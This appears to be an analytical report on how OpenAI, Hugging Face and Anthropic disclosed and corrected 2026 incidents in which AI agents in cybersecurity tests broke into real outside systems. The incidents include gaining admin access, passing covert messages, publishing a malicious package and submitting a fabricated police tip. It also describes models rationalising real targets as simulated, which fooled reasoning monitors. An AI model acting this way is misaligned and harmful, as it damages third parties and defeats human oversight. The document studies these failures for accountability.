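OpenAI's account changed most on what its staff had seen before the breach. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network, and responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that the test run could continue. A week later the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, and on 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator privileges on it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

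OpenAI's July statements included none of this history. Some of its employees knew of each event as it happened, since they had responded to it. The people who wrote the first post may not have known, since even the leaders who handled the July outage had been unaware of the message board. OpenAI published the post only a day after the link to Hugging Face emerged, and the writers may not have searched for older alerts in that time.

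That explanation becomes weaker with time. By 5 August OpenAI could tell a conference audience about the problem's origins in May and the outage in July. The detailed timeline that Willison built from the video of the talk does not include the 27 June alert, which became public on 26 August, 60 days after it happened. Investigators who had traced the agents' activity back to May are unlikely to have missed an alert from the company's own security tool, but the talk was short and its speakers had to leave things out. The record supports a finding that OpenAI as an organisation had this information in July, but does not show that anyone decided to conceal it.

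Press coverage of the talk also gave a tidier version than the final report. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), which relied on another outlet's account of the talk, says that OpenAI discovered its models' messages and shut the operation down in early July. According to the final report, responders recognised a message board in June but let the run continue, and leaders then dealt with the July outage without understanding what the agents had been doing. The report's version is more useful to other developers because it identifies a failure they could share, in which information reached one part of the company but not the people who needed it.

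Fear of litigation may have slowed disclosure. According to the report, OpenAI's outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were assisting its lawyers. Companies often set up investigations this way to try to keep the findings confidential in court. The risk of litigation was real by August. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the final report, and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. None of this shows that lawyers removed or delayed any particular fact.

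### Wording that misled

OpenAI's phrase "pre-release model" on 21 July suggested a product on its way to customers. A week later, the company described the same model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI presumably knew its own plans on both dates, so new evidence cannot explain the change, and the first wording was misleading. The error was probably not deliberate, because it made the company look worse than the facts did. That also gave OpenAI good reason to correct it quickly, as it did. The writer may have used "pre-release" for any model that the public cannot use.

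The correction could also have misled hurried readers into thinking that the whole incident was the work of experimental models. OpenAI wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That wording did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out that month. Agents running on Sol had broken into at least one Hugging Face server and read a small amount of private data, although they ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

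According to Dubach, OpenAI also said that Astra, the next model it was preparing to release, had not been involved. The final report does not retract that statement, but it adds that on 19 July a different internal model from the same family used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of Artifactory. OpenAI treats this as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. That distinction is legitimate, but the earlier denial was incomplete for anyone who wanted to know whether models related to Astra behaved in similar ways.

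OpenAI wrote in its first post that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." The sentence comes straight after a description of the models breaking into Hugging Face's servers, so "this anomalous activity" seems to mean the break-in. The press repeated the claim. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reported the discovery by OpenAI's team alongside the detection by Hugging Face's team.

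According to the final report, OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company says did not contribute to the breach of Hugging Face. That breach had ended six days earlier. The post's statement that OpenAI's security team discovered anomalous activity internally was literally true, but it gave the false impression that OpenAI had caught its models attacking another company. The next sentence of the post credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems before the two teams made contact, so a careful reader could have worked out who detected it first.

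OpenAI's employees had experienced this sequence of events in the two days before they published, so the company knew enough to write a clearer sentence. It is unclear from the record whether the ambiguity was deliberate. Neither July update mentions the sentence, and it was still in the post, unchanged, in late August. The phrase "pre-release model", which hurt the company's image, was corrected within a week, while the sentence that flattered its monitoring was corrected only indirectly, through a talk and a long report.

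Some critics objected to the announcement's overall tone. Its headline, which had OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident", left out that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His complaint is fair about the headline, but OpenAI admits responsibility directly in the opening paragraph, earlier than many companies do in their breach notices.

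### Hugging Face's corrections

Hugging Face also revised its account, as two quotations of the same passage from its technical timeline show. On 28 July, Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quoted a version in which the agent had abused a sandbox "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure". When Schneier quoted the passage on 3 August, it read "hosted by a user of a third-party infrastructure provider". The change moves responsibility from the provider towards one of its customers.

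The provider, Modal, had an obvious interest in that distinction. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* states that the attacker ran code only inside one customer's application, which that customer had left open to the internet, and that no other customers' work was affected. Forlini reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had "quietly updated" its text to make clear that Modal had not suffered a breach. The old wording was not strictly false, since the application did run on Modal's machines, but it seems misleading, because many readers would have taken it to mean that the agents had hacked Modal. Hugging Face fixed it within about two days.

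Dubach lists further corrections. On 30 July Hugging Face added that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test, and that an unknown third party had set up the outside application the agents abused. It also toned down a claim that the five datasets contained answers to the test, referring only to an apparent connection. Another edit distinguished the length of the whole campaign, about four and a half days, from that of the activity inside Hugging Face, about two and a half days. A customer deciding which days of logs to check would want the second figure.

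The reasons for these edits are less clear than the reasons for OpenAI's. Hugging Face may have learned more about the outside application after publication, or it may equally have known enough on 27 July and written too loosely. In the claim about the datasets that it later softened, it seems to have inferred more than the evidence supported, since a file's name can suggest that the file holds answers but can't prove it.

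It is also unclear how openly Hugging Face made the changes. Forlini called one of them quiet, but Dubach could date another, so the company may have marked some edits and not others. Without the two quotations, an outsider who first read the timeline in August would have had trouble finding out that the passage about the provider had changed. A security team that had suspended its use of Modal after reading the first version would have had no reason to check the timeline again.

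Months later, Hugging Face had not updated its first disclosure, which still said the company did not know which model had attacked it. Both of the guesses it made there about the model had turned out to be wrong. Anyone who found the page through a search would have had to find out which model it was from OpenAI or from press coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), which set the two companies' statements side by side. Hugging Face was right to preserve the original text, but a dated note above it with a link to the later timeline would have prevented the confusion.

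### What the final report left out

By late July OpenAI was under pressure to publish much more about the breach. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) collected the requests. John Schulman, a co-founder who had left the company, wanted a detailed transcript and asked whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted a list of 13 things to investigate. Penligent, a security company, listed eight things it said OpenAI had not disclosed. Penligent's list was too harsh, because OpenAI or Hugging Face had already partly answered some of its questions, such as why the models had chosen Hugging Face and whether they had altered the public models there.

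Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made similar demands. He asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked for redacted records of the agents' actions. OpenAI responded publicly by promising a technical report.

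Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt, the instructions that its researchers had given the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a developer can use unchanged or adapt. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's question about this. Forlini also noted that the report contained no code and left out the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI's speakers had shown at Black Hat. The report quotes a short request from 12 May for a missing file, but its longer example of a message is made up. Hugging Face's timeline had included specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

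OpenAI may have had reasons to withhold code and real messages, which could show an attacker how to repeat parts of the intrusion, although the talk had already made some messages public. Releasing the prompt would be less dangerous, and the report's own results show why it matters. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. If instructions can make so much difference, outsiders need to see the original ones to judge how far the model or the test was to blame. A prompt that said nothing about limits would suggest an easy remedy, while one that clearly forbade leaving the test environment would make the models' behaviour more worrying.

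The report also does not explain why staff thought on 27 June that the test run could continue. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing its processes and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Of the four outside accounts in the July update, the report discusses in detail what appear to be the two that the agents used in the attack, but it does not separately describe the two that they only read. On this point, the update remains more informative than the report, which was supposed to complete it.

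The two companies' timelines do not fully agree. According to Dubach, Hugging Face dates the first command with full control of the outside application to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed access of that kind is more than seven hours later, at 11:34. Different definitions or incomplete logs could account for the gap, but neither company has reconciled the times. OpenAI and the outside evaluators it had invited, METR and Redwood Research, also gave different explanations for why the agents went to Hugging Face. The evaluators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

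### Speed, completeness and visible corrections

OpenAI was right to publish its first post, although the post was incomplete and in places misleading. The company published it a day after linking its agents to the breach. If it had waited for the technical report, the public would have believed for another 36 days that an unknown attacker with an AI system had broken into Hugging Face. Security teams would have spent that time looking for a criminal, and Artifactory users would have had less reason to quickly install the fix that JFrog released in late July.

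An early statement does have drawbacks. Newspapers repeat it widely, and a correction five weeks later reaches fewer people. Its author is also likely to know least when the most people are reading. These are reasons to write the first statement more carefully, which OpenAI could have done without waiting. It could have given the dates of 19 and 20 July, admitted that Hugging Face had found the breach first, and said that it had not yet checked for earlier warnings. All of this was true on 21 July and did not depend on the investigation's results.

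The later accounts each had some value that a single final report would have lost. In its 28 July update, OpenAI identified the software that needed repair and disclosed that other services had been affected. The Black Hat talk gave defenders three weeks' more notice of how agents might cooperate. But a talk is a poor place for a correction, and Forlini noted that companies usually publish such details in a blog post or written report. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had accepted Black Hat's invitation because the incident was complex and the lessons were important to share. OpenAI did not add the new facts to its incident post, so from 5 to 26 August readers could learn about the message board and the events of May from the video of the talk or Willison's notes, but not from the post.

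OpenAI's dated updates were better than edits that leave no trace. The original text stayed below them, so a reader could see that "pre-release model" had become "research prototype" and when. However, nothing next to the old sentence shows that it has changed. Someone who skips the updates, or follows a link to a quotation from the original, will still get the wrong idea.

Dubach suggests labelling each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. OpenAI's statement that its models were trying to cheat on a test would then have been labelled an assessment, open to revision when outside evaluators read the agents' records, and the date of its own alert would have been labelled confirmed. The labels would make it harder to present a guess and a logged event as equally certain, though a company could still leave out an alert. For corrections, a short log at the top of the page would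 mostly suffice if it gave the date, the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change. Of these, both companies' revisions most often lacked the reason, without which a reader cannot tell whether the company had learned something new or was admitting something it already knew.

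## How Anthropic's list of incidents grew after its first review

Anthropic mostly had to revise its number of incidents, whereas OpenAI spent the summer of 2026 revising its account of one breach. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. On 9 October it described a group of less serious cases, in which its models had, among other things, sent forms to the State Department and the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found most of these cases by searching old records, so the length of its list depended on where and how it searched.

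### How a retrospective review works

A retrospective review is a search for incidents that nobody noticed when they happened. The developer chooses a set of records, usually transcripts, which log a model's reasoning and actions step by step. Software or another AI model searches them, and staff check the possible incidents by hand. The developer then notifies the affected organisations and publishes an account.

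Cases can drop out at every step. Staff may leave out the records of a test because they wrongly believe its machines were offline. The search tends to find only what its designers thought to look for. Someone checking a possible incident has to decide whether a server was real or part of the exercise, which is difficult when the exercise is designed to be realistic. Notification can fail because nobody at the affected organisation responds. Some cases that developers know about are never made public under the developers' names. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database kept by the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, includes two that companies shared anonymously.

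Checking by hand removes false alarms but doesn't find incidents that the search missed. A developer could also have people read a random sample of the records the search didn't flag, though this works poorly for rare events. If they read 3,000 transcripts and find nothing, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 contains an incident. In a collection of 100 million transcripts, about 100,000 could still contain one. A better test is to plant known cases among the records and see how many the search finds.

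### Three incidents in July

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. That day Anthropic found signs that Claude, its family of models, had reached the internet during tests, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It identified three incidents on 24 July, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had made contact with by then had not noticed anything.

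Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test sessions in which, it said, Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents came from six of these sessions. In all six, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the machines were online because of the misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic's testing contractor.

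In four of the sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining session, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

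The apparent scale depends on whether one counts organisations or systems. Anthropic's count of three organisations covers those whose infrastructure its models entered, and seems to exclude the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package. Some of those systems may have been automated scanners that were not harmed, but their owners would still have had reason to check them.

Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software and set-up around a model, while an alignment failure is a fault in the model's own behaviour. On this view, Claude had attacked real companies mainly because people had wrongly told it that nothing it could reach was real.

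Anthropic did not name the organisations. It promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the package incident within a week, and said it could not yet release the other transcripts. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent Anthropic questions on 10 August and found its reply of 24 August insufficient. In a second letter, Casar (2026) asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Anthropic had already said that neither company knew the machines were online, but that statement does not rule out that someone at either company saw a warning and failed to pass it on. Casar pointed out that a team at OpenAI had noticed the models' unauthorised communication in late May, but nobody had escalated its significance.

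### Why 141,006 is not a denominator

Six affected sessions out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The sessions were all cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had selected because they might have had internet access, so this figure should not be read as the rate at which Claude breaks into real systems. They did not include other kinds of tests, most training, or everyday use of Claude by employees and customers. Casar complained that the company had not fully explained which models, types of test and period the number covered.

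The rate is doubtful even for cybersecurity tests, because "could have obtained" internet access is a loose criterion. If only a tenth of the machines were online, the rate among those would be ten times as high. The sessions also differed in how much opportunity they gave a model to stray from its task. Those that led to incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, while a test that ends after a few minutes leaves little time for one to occur. Four of the six affected sessions were repeats of one test with one model, so they are closer to a single observation than to four.

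For ordinary customers, the rate is more likely to be too high than too low, because the tested models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products and had instructions to attack something. In an alert for companies that use AI agents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that two developers' disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

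### The sessions that the first search missed

In August, while compiling transcripts for an independent review that METR was preparing, Anthropic found a set of sessions with internet access that it had not searched. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

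Anthropic said it had used an "agentic search", in which an AI agent does the searching, because it had many records and wanted to disclose quickly. The error therefore occurred in choosing which records to examine, before anyone examined them. In July, Anthropic had described the 141,006 sessions as those in which Claude could have reached the internet, which made the set sound complete. In September, it described them as sessions in which "we believed" Claude could have done so.

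It is not clear when in August Anthropic learned of the missed sessions. Casar had asked whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and he says its 24 August reply did not fully answer the question. If Anthropic already knew of the missed sessions by then, it should have told him that its search was incomplete, even if it had not yet examined them.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. These included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, as well as training environments and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that a model starts to do part of a task. Anthropic first used software to flag transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. According to Anthropic, this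 search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known cases again is a useful check, since a search that missed them would be unreliable. But if those four were a random sample of all serious incidents in the records, a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. They were not a random sample, because all four came from tests built by the same contractor and had the same fault, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

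The four incidents also leave out at least one known case of Claude acting without permission on the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic left the case out of its September assessment and planned to study it separately.

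### From operational failure to biased reasoning

By September, Anthropic no longer thought a faulty test set-up was most of the explanation. It now also blamed two tendencies in its models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm. The company still believed the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline. The table compares its two explanations of the July cases.

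| Model | Anthropic on 30 July | Anthropic on 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Disregarded strong evidence that its surroundings were real, and stood down in re-runs only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the target was real and continued, in some sessions because it assumed the company was part of the exercise | Almost never questioned that assumption, but attacked much less often when new clues showed that it had no authorisation |
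| Internal research model | Stopped by itself on realising that the target was real, which gave grounds for cautious optimism | May have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most re-runs |

The main new evidence came from re-runs, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, changed the information it saw and checked whether its actions changed. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought everything was simulated, stronger hints that the targets were real should have made it hold back. The hints made it more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

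Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". So the change came partly from new evidence and partly from correcting an overstatement. A careful reader could have doubted the "operational failure" label in July, because some of the evidence was already in that month's post, which quoted Mythos 5 as reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet.

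The new explanation is incomplete because Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in the training of Mythos 5 and had not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth. In Anthropic's simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Those figures suggest improvement, but Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently in the real world.

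Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning confidently described everything as simulated and the monitor accepted that description. The company's wide retrospective search also relied on an AI model to read transcripts, so it could have the same weakness. It did find the Mythos 5 incident, but an incident with equally confident reasoning and fewer outward signs might be harder to catch.

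### Visa forms and a false police tip

The October report, *Investigating unintended model actions*, resulted from another change to Anthropic's search, which by then included tests in which Claude was supposed to have internet access so that it could practise on real websites. Staff first looked for incidents as serious as the earlier ones and found none, according to a passage quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). They then looked for milder cases, in which a model had dealt with a real system in a way they had not intended. Reporting milder cases is consistent with the September result, because Anthropic had ruled out only incidents of similar or greater severity.

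Anthropic sorted the new cases into four types of behaviour. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, these included running commands through basic software flaws, sending forms the model should not have sent and getting around restrictions on public data. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

Anthropic's report covered the visa forms without naming the agency, and the State Department supplied the figure of 20 applications. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, says the model sent 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026, while Hoefer's account puts both months in 2026. If PJ Media is right, more than 13 months passed between the first applications and publication, a longer gap than for the January incident.

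On 18 July, a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 led the model to a website that asked for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model invented a sighting of someone near the scene and submitted it. A spam filter caught the message before homicide investigators saw it. Police said that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told them on 7 October, nine days later and 81 days after the test.

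Anthropic said Claude seemed to have been producing example content for its task, without trying to mislead anyone. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the instructions had forbidden it to create accounts or submit destructive content but had not mentioned forms. This omission makes the mistake easier to understand. A contractor's faulty set-up cannot explain it, because the model is meant to be online in tests of this kind. The Super Intelligence Force, the new White House unit for overseeing AI, used harsher language, referring to "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Fraud normally implies intent to deceive, which nothing in Anthropic's account supports.

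Anthropic did not name the outside organisations, and said that some had asked it not to. Readers know about Philadelphia and the State Department because both made their own statements. Anthropic notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and restricted some kinds of internet access during this testing.

### The outside investigation

METR agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, and eight weeks from that date was 4 November. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

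METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by then. Anthropic had said it would give METR as much time as it needed, and the work may have started after the announcement, so the lack of findings does not by itself suggest a problem. But until METR reports, the public has only Anthropic's word that the missed sessions were an honest oversight and that the wider search was sound.

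### The correction to the GTG-1002 report

Anthropic had corrected an incident report before, in a case of misuse by people. In November 2025 it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it labelled GTG-1002 that had used Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic first wrote in its announcement that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

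The original figure was hundreds of times too high. The error mattered to Anthropic's argument, which presented the attack's speed as something human hackers could not match. Several requests per second is still faster than a person can type, but ordinary automated tools can easily send requests at that rate. Anthropic recorded the change in a dated note with both the old and the new wording.

Security researchers were more concerned that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. Kevin Beaumont was among those who criticised the omission, and another researcher, Daniel Card, dismissed the report as marketing. Anthropic had written that the attackers mostly used common, freely available tools, so there may have been few distinctive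 files to describe, but that is a weaker reason for leaving out network addresses. Without such traces, outsiders could not independently test the claim that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

### Credit and criticism

Some commentators praised Anthropic's openness about the 2026 incidents. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, called the September assessment one of the year's more uncomfortable self-assessments by a major AI developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described the search as a forensic exercise on a rare scale. Anthropic had identified all four incidents before the search began, so the headline gives the search too much credit.

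Casar thought the company was not treating the incidents seriously enough. He wrote that its earliest known case had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught any of the incidents. The fourth incident, disclosed a week later, strengthened his point because it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, criticised the delay in telling the Philadelphia police.

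Both views have some merit. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached in July did not know that a model had been in their systems, and they might never have found out if the company had not told them. Its first report also came only a week after the review began. But Anthropic described the review as "proactive", although it began only after a competitor's disclosure.

The July post also listed four differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's that made Anthropic look better. Two were that the problem was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that the newest model had stopped by itself. By September, Anthropic's own experiments had seriously weakened both claims. Yet in October, Mint still reported that Anthropic saw the model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. Anthropic had promised to update the July post if any details changed, but the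 only correction noted there, dated 3 August, concerns the name of the test in OpenAI's incident.

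## Affected services that are not named

Anthropic reported how many organisations its models had broken into but left nearly all of them unnamed. OpenAI similarly disclosed on 28 July that its models had used four accounts on four outside services in the Hugging Face breach, without naming any of the services. One was almost certainly Modal, which came forward itself. OpenAI still called another "Organization 1" in its August technical report, and the public knows very little about the other two.

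### The four accounts

In its July update, OpenAI described how the models had used each of the four accounts. They used one to relay outgoing internet traffic and prepare material for the attack, and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two, and OpenAI wrote that neither had helped them compromise Hugging Face. OpenAI also mentioned "a few accounts" that models had accessed during other evaluations, but did not say how many there were or how the models had used them.

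Two descriptions in the August report seem to match. Modal rents out computers for customers to run software on. One customer's application, CyberGym, ran code that anyone on the internet could submit. According to OpenAI, an agent took control of the customer's container, the sealed-off space where the application ran, and used it as a launchpad and outgoing relay. Organization 1 runs a platform where people store packaged software. On 9 July agents found one user's leaked account credentials in a public archive, and until 13 July they stored more credentials and attack files in that account.

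| Role in the July update | Likely match in the August report | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Relay and staging path | A customer's application on Modal | Probable: the role fits, and a source told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services |
| Data storage | A user's account at Organization 1 | Probable: the role and the leaked credentials both fit |
| Read-only | None | No match possible |
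| Read-only | None | No match possible |

Modal is not a perfect match. In July OpenAI wrote that the models had used "publicly exposed credentials" to get into the accounts, but in August it wrote that the application on Modal required no login. The discrepancy may be smaller than it appears, because the August report's list of events says that on 9 July agents shared a key for CyberGym along with instructions for exploiting the application. OpenAI does not explain where the key came from or whether anyone needed it. The roles also overlap slightly, because agents staged material at Organization 1 as well. Still, OpenAI mentions storage and staging at Organization 1 but no relay, so swapping Modal and Organization 1 would make the match worse.

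The two read-only accounts may be missing from the August report because of how OpenAI defined its subject. The relevant part covers outside parties whose exposed credentials the agents used to further the attack on Hugging Face, and by OpenAI's account these two did not further it. That is a coherent reason for leaving them out, but nobody outside knows what kind of services they were or what the agents read, and even read-only access can expose secrets.

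### How Modal became known

Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July originally mentioned an unnamed third-party provider. The next day Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that the agent had used a customer's application. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised an account at a second tech firm* cites him and two other sources. Quartz reports that a person familiar with the matter also told Reuters that Modal was one of OpenAI's four services.

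OpenAI was less forthcoming. It declined to comment specifically on Modal's customer and referred Reuters to its update, according to Financial Express' *After Hugging Face, OpenAI’s rogue AI agent hacks another tech firm*. On 30 July, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) noted that OpenAI had still not directly confirmed Modal's involvement. OpenAI named Modal in its August report and repeated Modal's assurance that the platform was intact.

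OpenAI does not explain the pseudonym where it introduces Organization 1. The simplest explanation is that Modal had already spoken publicly and Organization 1 had not. Organization 1 may have asked for anonymity, or OpenAI may withhold names unless the company agrees. The need to clear stolen files out of the account before naming the company was a good reason for anonymity in July, but would have been a weak one five weeks later.

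Modal came forward, but Bubna referred to the party whose application the agents took over only as "a Modal customer". The company presumably knows who that customer is. The account holder at Organization 1 is also anonymous, so neither of the parties whose property the agents actually used has been named.

### Platform, account or ordinary use

An intruder compromises a platform by gaining control of systems that serve many customers. This happened at Hugging Face, where agents ran commands on production servers, so every customer had reason to replace credentials and check for changes.

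When an intruder takes over one customer's account or application but not the platform itself, only that customer and anyone who relies on what the customer publishes need to respond. Modal reported no effect on its other customers. At Organization 1, an agent added a new label to an existing collection of software in the user's account. A new label does not by itself change what people get when they download under an old one, so the risk may be small. But people who download from that account cannot check, because they do not know it was the one affected.

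Agents can also use a public service as any visitor might. OpenAI wrote that its models had used text-sharing sites and screenshot services, among other services, without compromising the platforms or any accounts there. Such use can still do harm. A moderator of the German-language wiki had to clean up after agents that did not need to break in. An operator may also be hosting stolen data without knowing it.

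Journalists often lost these distinctions when they wrote about Modal. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quoted Bubna's statement that the platform "was not compromised in any way" but also called Modal the second company that OpenAI's agents had hacked. Stanciuc (2026) titled an article *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, but its summary correctly referred to an account. Financial Express reported the hack of another tech firm in its headline and explained further down that Modal itself had not been hacked. Reuters was more careful, writing "an account" in one headline and "a customer" in another, *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026).

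The confusion continued on 26 August, when Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* described the agents as looking for answers on the "Hugging Face and Modal platforms". OpenAI's own report makes this mistake easy. Its introduction refers to exploitation of Hugging Face and "one other service", presumably Modal, but the report doesn't explain that Modal's platform was unharmed until twelve pages later.

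Modal runs code for many customers on shared machines, so its business depends on their trust that one customer's code cannot reach another's. Customers would have reason to leave if that isolation were breached, but not if one customer had left an application open to the internet, although that might prompt others to check their own settings. There is no public evidence that Modal lost business, but it thought the risk serious enough to publish its own statement. OpenAI or Hugging Face could have spared Modal some of this trouble by writing from the start that the agents had taken over "an application that a customer ran on Modal".

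Anthropic's three July incidents look more like the Hugging Face incident than the Modal one, because Anthropic's models entered the organisations' own infrastructure, including a live database. If that database held information about people, or if the security company that Mythos 5 entered holds its clients' data, more people had reason to check whether they were affected than in Modal's case, and they had to rely on the organisations to tell them.

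### Reasons for keeping names back

The strongest reason not to name an affected service is that the victim has asked for anonymity. The affected organisation did nothing to invite the agent, and it may want to tell its customers before they read about it in the press. Anthropic said that some of the organisations in its October report had asked not to be named. But a victim's wishes should carry less weight when other people's data is involved, since the victim may also be hiding its own poor security. Public bodies also have a weaker claim to anonymity. The veto that Services Australia wanted over OpenAI's publication would have been hard to defend for more than a few days, because Australians have an interest in how their government protects its systems.

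An unrepaired weakness justifies withholding a service's name only until the weakness is repaired. OpenAI's brief withholding of Artifactory's name is consistent with this. The same reason could have justified briefly withholding Modal's name, because other people might have looked for the same open application. At Organization 1, the weakness was a set of leaked credentials that the user or the company could cancel in minutes, so by late August the name should not have helped an attacker.

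Nothing public suggests that police asked OpenAI to keep Organization 1's name private. Hugging Face reported its breach to law enforcement, and the FBI declined to comment when Forlini asked about the case. Police sometimes ask victims to stay quiet so that a suspect does not destroy evidence or flee, but there was no unknown intruder to alert once OpenAI had said that its own models were responsible. Police might still want to find whoever first leaked the credentials.

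It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a contract prevents a company from naming an affected service. Modal, a cloud company, may have promised to keep its customers' identities confidential, which could explain why it has not named the owner of the application. This explanation fits OpenAI less well, because its agents got into Organization 1 through a stranger's account, which could happen without any contract between the two companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have cited a contract as its reason for withholding names.

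Modal had done little wrong but still appeared in headlines about a hack, which supports the worry about reputation. If Organization 1's managers read those headlines, they may well have preferred a pseudonym. Most of the damage came from imprecise descriptions, though, and Modal could answer them because people knew it was involved. A pseudonym can also cast suspicion on other companies. OpenAI describes Organization 1's business in enough detail that a specialist could list candidates, and every company on that list comes under some suspicion.

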